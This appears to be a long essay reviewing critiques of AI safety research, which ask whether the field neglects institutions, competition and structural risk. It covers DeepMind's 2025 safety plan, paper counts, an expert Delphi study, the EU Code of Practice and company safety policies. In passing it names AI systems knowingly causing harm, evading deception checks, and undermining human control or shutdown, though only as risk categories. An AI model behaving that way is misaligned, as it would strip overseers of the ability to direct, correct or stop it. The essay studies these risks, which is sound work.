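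Searching scholarly publications is a natural way to learn what a field thinks. The review's search came more than five years after the 2019 essay, which was long enough for the essay's ideas to reach journals. If safety researchers kept their best work on institutions in forums, they missed peer review from political scientists and sociologists that might have improved it. The review therefore shows a gap in peer-reviewed writing about AI catastrophe up to September 2024, though it doesn't show that AI safety as a whole had the same gap.

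### One text for each camp

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, used a much smaller sample of one text for each of three groups. They compared the groups' "sociotechnical imaginaries", Jasanoff's term for shared visions of a desirable future achieved through science and technology. For people worried about existential risk, they chose *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superhuman AI for decades. For those who want to speed AI up, they chose *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen. For the critics, they chose the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works with communities that technology has harmed.

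MIRI's text came out in the same year as the paper, so it isn't outdated, but it may not be typical. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose MIRI because they considered it the largest and most established organisation in its camp, but its view that disaster is nearly certain without drastic action is at the pessimistic end of AI safety. When they discuss people who might think they underestimate long-term dangers, they cite Dafoe's 2018 research agenda on governing AI and a 2025 paper that Krueger co-wrote, but they don't analyse either as an example of how safety researchers think. They do say that their study is a snapshot and doesn't cover every position.

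Even this text covers more than the scope objection would suggest. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's own summary, MIRI blames an arms race driven by powerful incentives, says AI laboratories are not taking the problem seriously, and wants governments to agree on a way to halt development. They nevertheless call MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic". This seems wrong to me because MIRI is asking people to act, like a doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation.

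The critics have a better case when they point out that MIRI offers a single remedy, a global "off switch" that governments and experts would operate.

Oldenburg and Papyshev apply the charge of determinism even-handedly. They find it in Andreessen, who treats free markets as the only way to achieve prosperity, and in DAIR, which expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist. But if it is deterministic to predict a bad outcome unless people adopt a proposed remedy, then nearly every warning is deterministic, including the critics' own.

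The critics also disagree about who belongs to the camp they criticise. Bareis and colleagues write that Andreessen helped bring the existential-risk agenda into American policymaking. Oldenburg and Papyshev treat him as that agenda's leading opponent, which fits his manifesto much better. Mistakes like this give defenders some reason to complain that critics don't know the field well.

### When "safety" takes in everything

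Brian Chen, policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, objects to the widening of "safety" itself. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) responded to a speech that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave on 1 November 2023. Harris said that safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats against individuals and communities. Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that combined rules for the most advanced models with measures on housing, work and education. Many campaigners welcomed this broader scope, but Chen worried that it would change what they could ask for.

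Chen drew on *The First Civil Right*, by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s the Truman administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless violence" by white mobs. Murakawa argues that this wording made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate. Reformers then tried to make the police more professional and their procedures fairer, and it became harder to question how much the state punished people. Chen feared that "safe AI" would similarly leave campaigners with standards, audits and reporting requirements, while companies kept collecting data and weakening workers' power.

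Suppose warehouse workers object to software that times their every movement, and want to be able to refuse it. A regulator classifies their complaint as a safety problem and requires the company to check that the software is accurate and to report injuries. The company passes the audit, the timing continues, and the workers still can't refuse it.

A defender can't answer this argument by listing the social harms that safety researchers now study, because Chen worries about that list getting longer. But his conclusion doesn't always follow. Standards can change who bears a danger, as when Pennsylvania's guidance led companies to keep two people in each self-driving test car. Reports can also give campaigners evidence for demanding a ban. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the bureaucracy Chen feared was less durable than he expected. Chen accepts that AI should be safe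 and praises people who work on it, so his complaint is about what happens when safety becomes the only acceptable reason to object to a system.

### Who gains from warnings of catastrophe?

James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, makes a more hostile argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He says the people who warn most loudly about superhuman AI are often the people building it. By talking about extinction, they present themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", who need huge investment and little regulation so that someone less responsible doesn't build it first. Meanwhile, he argues, governments pay less attention to workers already managed by algorithms and to people under automated surveillance.

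Part of his account is structural. He describes companies that justify speed by pointing to rivals in China or to competitors who release models without safeguards. He adds that the race also gives them an excuse. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us." This is a strong version of the fixed-structure objection, because it gives developers a motive for describing competition as outside their control. One way to test whether a company is making an excuse is to look at what it does about rules that would also bind its rivals, which it should welcome if competition really is the obstacle.

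O'Sullivan relies on individual examples rather than a systematic sample. His best example is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board cited concerns about his candour, but employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned. The episode shows that a board with a formal duty to restrain a company may lose to its investors and staff. It doesn't show that warnings about AI are insincere, and a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it.

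In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) take the argument further. They say that in a typical moral panic, authorities exaggerate the threat from some marginal group, whereas in the panic over AI, the alarm comes mainly from the executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading companies, who thereby advertise how powerful their products are. They also think that protesters who attack "AI" in general unintentionally help these companies by making very different technologies look like one unstoppable thing.

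This account fits some executives but not MIRI, which sells no AI models and wants governments to stop companies from building the most powerful ones. A critic who treats executives and MIRI as a single camp will misjudge at least one of them.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments in which headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This answers the claim about public opinion fairly well. But O'Sullivan is mainly concerned with money and government attention, which are more limited than people's capacity to worry, and the experiments didn't measure either.

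### What would satisfy the critics?

Safety researchers can fairly ask critics to say what would satisfy them. Critics first said that the field ignored institutions. If researchers then study institutions and critics say that this absorbs their complaint without answering it, it may look as though no response could ever be good enough. Unless critics explain what would be enough, researchers can't learn from the objection or show that they have met it.

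Most of the critics have said what they want, though rarely in the form of a test.

| Critic | What they ask for | Could safety researchers supply it by widening their analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Lazar and Nelson | Research that places technical risks within wider social systems | Yes |
| Bareis and colleagues | Predictions that deal with ownership, infrastructure and regulation, and attention to the interests of those who make them | Yes |
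| Oldenburg and Papyshev | Public records of harm, compensation, small trials of policies, and forums where the public helps judge the results | In part; governments would have to set most of this up |
| O'Sullivan | Citizens' assemblies with real authority, a say for workers, public or cooperative ownership of computing power, proof of safety before release, and international limits | No; this needs new laws and different owners |
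| Chen | A challenge to mass data collection and to the decline of workers' power | No |

The demand is therefore reasonable, and most critics can partly meet it. The reply concerns how researchers analyse risk, so it can answer the requests in the first two rows if enough researchers have done the work. No analysis, however wide, could satisfy O'Sullivan, because he wants different people to have power. Critics can't fairly blame researchers for failing to create citizens' assemblies, but they can reasonably ask whether researchers support them. Some of O'Sullivan's requests should be easy for researchers to support. MIRI, for example, also wants international limits on the most dangerous research.

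The critics are vaguer about how much would be enough. Bareis and colleagues offer a checklist for judging papers on existential risk, which includes whether the authors have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI. Almost everyone who writes about AI, including its critics, has such an interest, and the checklist has no rule for when it should count against a paper. Lazar and Nelson don't say what share of the research would have to be sociotechnical before the technical agenda stopped prevailing.

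Chen has the most to clarify, since he objects to widening but doesn't describe a safety rule he would accept. DAIR's research philosophy suggests one possibility. In it, DAIR says that communities should help formulate the problem as well as solve it, that researchers should pay them for their work, and that refusing to build a technology is sometimes the right result. In the warehouse, workers would then help decide what the audit looked for and could reject the timing software even if it passed.

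## 2025 and 2026: What safety researchers now study

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025) that the field's work has not changed as much as its language. If he is right, critics who ask for research on institutions may not yet have it. Casper thinks the field concentrates on alignment, which means getting AI systems to serve the goals and intentions of their operators. He argues that alignment would be enough only if no catastrophe came from complicated effects across society and the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. He compares AI with nuclear technology. Power stations and bombs nearly always do what their users want, but people are still in danger of nuclear war because of institutions. He wants the field to prioritize governments' capacity, transparency and preparation for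 disasters.

A reader who works on technical alignment asked whom Casper thought he was arguing against, since nearly every alignment researcher the reader could think of talks about governance and competitive races. Casper answered that he was interested in what people do. He thought most researchers who work on supervising advanced models, interpreting them or catching them in deception act as if alignment were enough.

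The reader replied with two good points. First, anyone who defines the field as the people doing technical work will of course find it doing technical work. Second, some organisations had changed what they do. MIRI had left technical alignment for governance, and 80,000 Hours was steering people into governance and public outreach about as often as into technical research. But the 80,000 Hours comparison was a guess, and the reader didn't know how Open Philanthropy, a major funder, divided its grants. Both sides were willing to judge the field by its actions but had almost no numbers.

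Another commenter expected today's institutional problems to matter for only a few decades, after which systems much smarter than people would solve most coordination problems. The commenter also thought that much of the work of getting there safely is technical. Someone who holds these views can accept everything in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay and still spend a career on alignment.

### Google DeepMind's plan

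In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan for preventing harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole. Its first author is Rohin Shah, who had argued with Krueger about the word "structural" two years earlier. Allan Dafoe is another of the 30 authors, and the plan cites his 2019 essay. Its authors therefore knew about the structural perspective when they chose what to include.

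They divide risks into four areas according to what would reduce them.

| Area | What goes wrong | What the plan does |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | Covers it, with security, limits on access and monitoring |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | Covers it, with better oversight in training and safeguards in case training fails |
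| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | Sets it aside, because ordinary safety engineering should make severe harm very unlikely |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm | Sets it aside, because it often needs new norms or institutions |

Shah and his co-authors call structural risks "a much bigger category" and say that developers find them much harder to address. Their examples include companions and entertainment that draw people away from more genuine pursuits, growing inequality, dictatorships that AI makes harder to overthrow, and people gradually losing control as AI takes over political and economic work. This list is wide for an engineering document and goes well beyond the wars and monopolies in the 2019 essay.

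The definitions leave a gap because three of the four take the developer's intent as their standard. Suppose a developer uses its own model to help a government silence its opponents. No user has defied the developer, the model has done what its makers wanted, and the harm is not a mistake. It may not be structural either, because a fuller definition later in the plan limits structural risks to harms that no human or AI intends. The authors acknowledge that their four areas don't cover everything. They also warn that AI could concentrate power among those who control it, but they discuss this under misuse, where the developer is the one trying to stop it.

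A sympathetic reader will see a division of labour, since the plan is about technical work and people who train models can't write competition law. The authors say that technical solutions are only half of the picture, and they want shared standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. They also expect their methods to help regulators. For example, a law requiring chatbots to treat election candidates even-handedly would achieve little if developers couldn't train a model to follow such a loose instruction.

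A less sympathetic reader will say that the acknowledgement changes nothing, because the measures against misuse and misalignment would be almost exactly the same without the passages about structural risks. A division of labour also works only if somebody else addresses structural risks. Shah and his co-authors write that people may need a broader political discussion to decide what counts as a solution, and they leave the development of approaches to future work. They think there is in principle plenty of time, because structural harms build up slowly. This is hard to reconcile with their own assumptions that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and that AI could then speed up AI research so much that people have very little time to react.

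This division of labour is sensible in a plan for a team of engineers. Other people at Google DeepMind may be working on the institutional half, and a technical plan might not mention them. But the plan gives the reply little support, because it shows that people who know the structural perspective well can adopt its vocabulary without changing their research programme. The company is also one of the competitors and decides when to release its own models, so it can't treat the race entirely as a problem for others to solve.

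Winner's complaint about the burden of proof applies to the plan too. The plan says that nobody would suffer harm from artificial general intelligence if nobody built it, but rejects this option because people would lose the benefits. It lists better schools and health care among the hoped-for benefits, and cites an estimate that raising living standards worldwide could be worth 13,500 trillion dollars. Decisions to forgo such benefits, it says, "require significant evidence and careful consideration". The plan gives reasons for this judgement, which is part of what the framing test asks for, but it doesn't require equally strong evidence from those who want to build it.

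### Counting papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) wrote the fullest review of published work, *AI Safety for Everyone*, to defend AI safety against the charge that it is all about extinction. They searched the same two indexes as the review of 81 papers about catastrophe, but looked for any work on AI whose title, abstract or keywords used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". Their search, finished on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. After reading and screening, they kept 383.

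They sorted these into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, as when a model misclassifies an image because its training data was badly labelled. The second most common was a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its decisions. The least common was undesirable behaviour by AI systems, which includes the few papers directly about existential risk. Critics who think that safety researchers write mostly about existential risk are therefore wrong about the peer-reviewed literature, at least up to 2023.

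The same list supports a different criticism, since none of the eight types is a failure of a company, a market or a government. The closest is research on whether a system is safe in the wider setting where people use it. However, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh built their categories on an earlier list from DeepMind, and they excluded papers whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe algorithms, which would probably have ruled out a paper on antitrust law. Like Bareis and colleagues, they also left out the forums where Critch and others wrote about competition, which they acknowledge. Their review covers what technical safety researchers publish, so it can't be used to estimate how much institutional research exists alongside it.

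*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) has more recent figures, which cover research on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability were the subject of 14% of academic papers (438 of 3,140) and 20% of company papers (255 of 1,272). The companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and about testing and evaluation, both of which grew quickly. Policy and governance stayed a low priority throughout, as did risks that appear after a product's release. Paper counts are an imperfect measure, because someone who advises a minister or drafts a company's rules may publish nothing. They also don't directly measure how many people companies employ on each type of risk, or what they spend.

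Researchers who mention a social harm don't necessarily work on it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares AI safety and AI ethics papers that engage with the other field to those that don't. Depending on how they engaged, 36% to 41% of the engaging papers raised a group of harms that includes automated decisions people can't examine, compared with 27% of the rest. Yet only 3% to 10% of the engaging papers dealt with transparency or explainability, the obvious technical remedy. Some researchers may have preferred a legal remedy, so this doesn't prove neglect. The two fields engaged with each other most often on value alignment and almost never on technical robustness. On value alignment, the sharpest critics doubted that anyone could combine people's conflicting values into a single target for a machine.

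Some researchers leave institutions out deliberately. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines whether different alignment techniques could fail in the same way, sets aside "the integrated sociotechnical nature of safety" to keep the analysis focused. This is reasonable for one paper, but if a hundred researchers each make the same choice, the literature will omit institutions even if all of them think institutions matter. The 2019 essay was written to make people notice outcomes like this.

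The reply's first premise therefore describes what researchers say much more accurately than what they publish. The two counts end in November 2023 and March 2025, so they can't rule out a later change. MIRI's move into governance also shows that some organisations have changed their work as well as their vocabulary.

### What 272 experts worry about

The best recent evidence of what specialists say is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Between September and November 2025, the researchers asked 272 people in 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk over the next five years, and 214 completed all three rounds.

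Panellists came from universities, companies, governments and civil society. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. Some received invitations, colleagues nominated others, and some put themselves forward. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 took part. The panel was 68% male, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Many panellists are also co-authors of the paper, as is Casper. The panel included specialists in policy, ethics and risk management as well as AI safety researchers.

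For each risk they knew about, panellists spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable harm that is harder to measure, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

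| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Two of the five most severe risks are about structure, so the panel plainly saw sources of danger beyond machines and the people who misuse them. The scores are too close to rank the five against one another, but when Saeri's team asked everyone to pick three top concerns from the whole list, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

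The panel also seems to have thought it easier to slow a race than to stop power from concentrating. With practical measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition fell by about ten percentage points, compared with seven for power centralisation, which had started slightly higher. The difference is small and comes from groups of experts that only partly overlapped, but it suggests that specialists don't regard competition as inevitable.

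The probabilities deserve some scepticism. Saeri and colleagues point out that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than good forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the team says the bank had no influence on the results.

Panellists also rated how vulnerable different groups are and how much responsibility each has for reducing the risks. For nearly every risk, the typical vulnerability score was 4 or 5 out of 5 for users and for "affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees subject to automated decisions. On responsibility, affected stakeholders scored only 2 or 3 for most risks, while developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities scored 4 or 5. Saeri and colleagues note that aircraft passengers are similarly vulnerable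 and depend on manufacturers for their safety, but that mandatory standards and liability give manufacturers strong reasons to be careful. They think the equivalents for AI are weak or missing, so those who could reduce the danger have too little reason to.

This finding lends some support to Google DeepMind's division of labour. Saeri and colleagues say that market structure and the distribution of wealth are matters for competition policy and labour protections, and that developers' safety teams can't resolve them. But the panel also thought that developers were highly responsible for most risks, including ones that Google DeepMind's plan sets aside.

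The study answers the authority objection less well. One panellist warned that giving affected people responsibility for the risks would misplace accountability, because they lack the power to reduce them. That is a good reason not to ask warehouse workers to fix the software that times them, but it doesn't justify leaving them out when researchers decide what counts as a catastrophe. The entry rules excluded anyone whose only qualification was having been harmed by AI. The scale depends on such decisions, and Saeri and colleagues admit that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also say that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data would not settle them. These admissions are unusually frank for a risk study and partly answer the framing objection.

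### Wider harms or wider causes?

Researchers who want to broaden AI safety propose different ways to do it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) focus on harms, arguing that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They write that many safety researchers would probably agree with this definition but don't follow it in practice. These researchers tend to treat work on bias, privacy or the private concentration of power as marginal, and reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes that future systems might cause or for a branch of engineering.

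They think this matters because a field's boundaries influence what its members read, who works with whom, and which experts politicians consult. They want people who study social harms to be included in political discussions of AI safety. Like the 2019 essay's call for social scientists, this would bring in only more experts. Chen would also worry about treating so many complaints as safety issues.

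Researchers can study more harms without studying more causes. An engineer working on discrimination, for example, can look only at the model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes software that American health organisations used to decide which patients needed extra care. The software predicted a patient's future costs and used them to measure how ill the patient was. But because of existing inequalities, Black patients cost less than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but missed it because the cause lay in American health care, which made cost a bad measure of illness.

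David Krueger wants researchers to study more of the causes of AI risk. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he called safety a common good in which nobody has enough reason to invest. For example, a system might earn its owner a billion dollars but have a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, and almost all of the risk falls on people other than the owner.

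Krueger also argued that alignment research could make matters worse before it makes them better. Nobody wants to release a system that ignores instructions. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful and its owner has a strong incentive to release it, although nobody yet understands it well enough to trust it. He calls this stage the "ditch of danger". Casper similarly worries that better alignment will speed up AI development and make misuse more harmful. If they are right, engineers can't work on alignment and leave incentives to others, because progress on alignment changes those incentives. This doesn't make alignment research a mistake, since people may still need it to get across the ditch. Casper's reader pointed out that the fact that laboratories sometimes ignore good precautions against dangerous viruses is no argument against inventing them.

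Krueger said almost all the technical work people usually discuss falls into a single category, and he wanted much more technical work to support governance. As far as he could tell, nobody in AI safety understood the AI ethics community very well. Like Critch's 2021 complaint, this is an insider's impression that isn't based on a count.

The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which Krueger co-wrote, looks for projects that both communities could support. Its other authors include Kirk-Giannini and Victoria Krakovna, who was also a core contributor to Google DeepMind's plan. A researcher can therefore hold the wider view and still help write a plan that sets most of it aside. A defender of the reply could fairly say that Krakovna has widened her analysis, and a critic could just as fairly point to how much her employer's plan leaves out.

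### The neglected organisation

Two papers from 2026 say that researchers still neglect the organisations that build AI. Kroll and colleagues argue that most AI safety research tries to make components more reliable, demands better performance from them, or carries out audits and paperwork without checking whether these reduce harm. They think a good score on AUC, a common measure of a model's accuracy, reveals little about safety, because accidents can happen even when every part works as its makers specified.

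*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, published in September 2026 by Emilio Barkett and three co-authors, reaches a similar conclusion from closer to the safety field. It criticises researchers for concentrating on AI systems becoming too powerful or escaping control, and paying far less attention to whether the companies building them are drifting towards failure. Its title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals on earlier flights, but because those flights landed safely, managers came to treat the erosion as normal. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was dangerous, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

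Barkett and his co-authors identify four causes of such drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, organisations that keep warnings from the people who could act on them, and overseers who grow too close to those they oversee. Their main example of the third is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Operators had got used to handling small faults informally, so information about them never reached anyone who could see the pattern. The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the fourth, because Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work for the regulator. They argue that all four causes are now present in AI companies. Each release that passes without disaster makes it harder to argue for caution over the next, more capable model.

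The case studies are good evidence of how organisations drift, but Barkett's team chose three disasters and no organisations that stayed safe, and it accepts that the cases don't show how often drift ends in failure. The team's claim about neglect also rests on its own reading of the literature rather than a count of papers. The claim needs some qualification, because Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside had made organisational risk one of their four main categories in 2023. Still, it fits the counts of papers, and Kroll and colleagues agree with it even though they reject talk of existential risk altogether and Barkett's team treats catastrophe as a serious possibility. The agreement is less independent than it looks, because both groups draw heavily on Vaughan and the same studies of industrial accidents.

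In 1992 Freudenburg made much the same complaint about the assessment of older technologies. If the complaint is still fair, most safety research has yet to meet even the scope objection, the one that the structural perspective answers best. Barkett and his co-authors recommend safety teams that managers can't overrule when under pressure to release a product, anonymous reporting of incidents, and outside investigators modelled on the NTSB. They don't think more safety checks would be enough, because a company can complete every check it has set itself and still drift towards disaster.

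## 2025 and 2026: What companies and regulators assess

Companies can ignore recommendations like those of Barkett and his co-authors more easily than a list of risks that a regulator expects them to assess. Such lists are therefore a good test of whether the structural perspective has changed what people do. The European Union has an unusually detailed list. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models, which the law describes as having "systemic risk", to assess and reduce that risk, and a code of practice describes one way to do so.

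### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every company that signs the Code must assess.

| Risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | The model makes attacks or accidents with such materials much easier or more harmful |
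| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | The model enables large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems |
| Harmful manipulation | The model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

Three of these are mainly misuse risks, and loss of control is mainly an accident risk. The compulsory list therefore closely resembles the division between misuse and accidents that Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to change in 2019. Signing the chapter is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may shape what people around the world expect of AI developers.

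Signatories must also list risks beyond these four that their model might pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power. Signatories then analyse each risk and decide whether it is systemic.

A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the businesses that build on a model. A company could drop the risk that its model helps employers reject women unfairly, arguing that this isn't specific to advanced models because a recruitment tool built on an old, weak model can do the same. Concentration of power would be harder to drop on this ground, because the most advanced models probably confer the most power. But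 the company makes the decision, and it might gain that power. It does have to tell the EU's AI Office how it decided, so it can't leave a risk out silently.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The list changed as the experts redrafted it.

| Version | Discrimination | Democracy | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft | Compulsory, if illegal and on a large scale | Compulsory where manipulation threatens it; otherwise a risk to consider | Not named, though companies had to consider society's reliance on a few models |
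| Third draft | Optional | Optional, apart from manipulation | Not named in the list that critics quoted |
| Final version | An example to draw on | An example to draw on, apart from manipulation | An example to draw on |

According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts chose the compulsory risks by asking whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how to do so. Discrimination met these criteria. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) gave proportionality and specific measures as drafting principles and moved discrimination to the optional list.

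Critics had already complained about the first draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a campaign group, thought that it neglected current, well-evidenced risks to rights "in favor of theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". The third draft angered more people. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) pointed out that the Hiroshima code of conduct, an international agreement on advanced AI, includes discrimination and privacy. The second draft had listed that agreement among the frameworks that showed whether a risk was widely recognised, so by the experts' own earlier standard there was a good case for keeping discrimination.

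Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors also report that someone at a workshop on the draft spoke of the need to ask less of AI companies so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. They conclude that the drafters were giving way to corporate pressure, but one remark is weak evidence for that. If they are right, competition between regions helped determine which risks companies have to assess, and that should interest a structural analyst at least as much as a constructivist.

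Politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected too. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Benifei, Artigas and colleagues told the responsible European commissioner that making the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary "was never the intention". They argued that the drafters had confused whether a model is subject to the extra duties with which risks its provider must assess. A model's capabilities help determine whether the duties apply, but once they do, the letter argued, the provider should assess every kind of systemic risk, including harm that comes simply from how many people use the model.

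The law supports both sides. It defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which favours the drafters. But the definition also includes harm to fundamental rights, and CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's explanatory text names discrimination and loss of privacy among the dangers. The drafters therefore had to choose between two defensible readings. The framing objection is about that choice, which determined the harms every company must look for.

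The critics had some influence on the result. In a joint letter available from CDT (2025), civil-society groups complained that the third draft included rights only "on an informational basis". In the final version, signatories must consider risks to rights when they make their own list of risks. Outsiders also had many chances to comment, and the drafters received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. This partly answers the authority objection, although the independent experts decided what to do with the comments.

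### Organisations and competitors in the Code

The Code is much stronger on how a company organises itself. Samwald and colleagues want a senior manager who isn't responsible for research or products to monitor systemic risk. Uber had no such separation in 2018. The Code also requires a "healthy risk culture". Signs of one include incentives that discourage staff from taking excessive risks, anonymous surveys about whether people feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against those who report dangers to the authorities. The Code, which leading companies had signed, therefore already contained much of what Barkett's team recommended in 2026.

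This answers a good part of the scope objection, since it makes a company's structure and incentives matter to safety. But it treats them as ways of controlling a risk that starts with the model. A signatory has to estimate how likely its model is to help someone build a weapon, and assign enough people, money and computing power to that task, but it doesn't have to estimate how much a rushed release raises the likelihood.

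The assessments mostly take competitors' behavior as given. For instance, a company doesn't have to meet the Code's security commitment for a model less capable than one anyone can already download. This exemption is sensible because thieves would have little reason to steal the weaker model. But it also means that one company's decision to publish a model can release many others from this duty, and the Code treats that decision as fixed.

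Winner's complaint that existing practice sets the standard also applies to the Code. A model that was on sale before the Code appeared can serve as a "safe reference model" if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model that performs no better and raises no new concerns then needs no independent outside evaluation. Regulators need a baseline, and testing every minor update from scratch would be wasteful, but the older model counts as safe largely because it was already on sale.

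The company developing a more capable model bears the burden of proof, as Winner wanted. It may go ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable, with a margin for error, and it must justify that finding to the AI Office. This also partly answers the framing objection, because the company must give reasons for the amount of risk it accepts. But the company chooses the threshold, and it has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

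The Code gives the people at risk a smaller part. It lists interviews with members of the public, community consultations and regular talks with those affected only as examples of how companies may gather information, and it gives nobody outside the company a vote on what risk is acceptable.

### What the companies' own policies track

The largest developers also have their own safety policies, which describe what they will do when a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. They revise these policies often. In 2025 they set thresholds for the following risks.

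| Company and policy | Risks with a threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI that automates or greatly speeds up AI research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI that speeds up AI research; models that might undermine human control |

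None of these thresholds concerned incentives, market power or the company's own organisation. The policies included internal committees and reporting lines but, as in the EU Code, these were meant to manage dangers from models. No company committed to stop if, say, its safety staff fell below a certain share of its workforce or its testing time fell below a certain number of weeks, though both would be easy to measure.

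In its policy, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Competition was therefore a possible reason to relax a safeguard, although from a structural perspective it would be a source of danger.

OpenAI also said it would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Slow changes such as growing inequality or dependence on a few companies would mostly fail the last test, however large they became. In the 2025 version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which it said it would handle through other measures, such as rules against using its products for political campaigning.

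### Two editions of a report for governments

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence, after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its chair, Bengio, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU Code. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, the review divides dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and makes no policy recommendations. These categories are close to misuse, accidents and structure, so a review that many governments rely on includes something like the structural category. Because the review imposes no duties, it can also cover dangers that no developer could test for.

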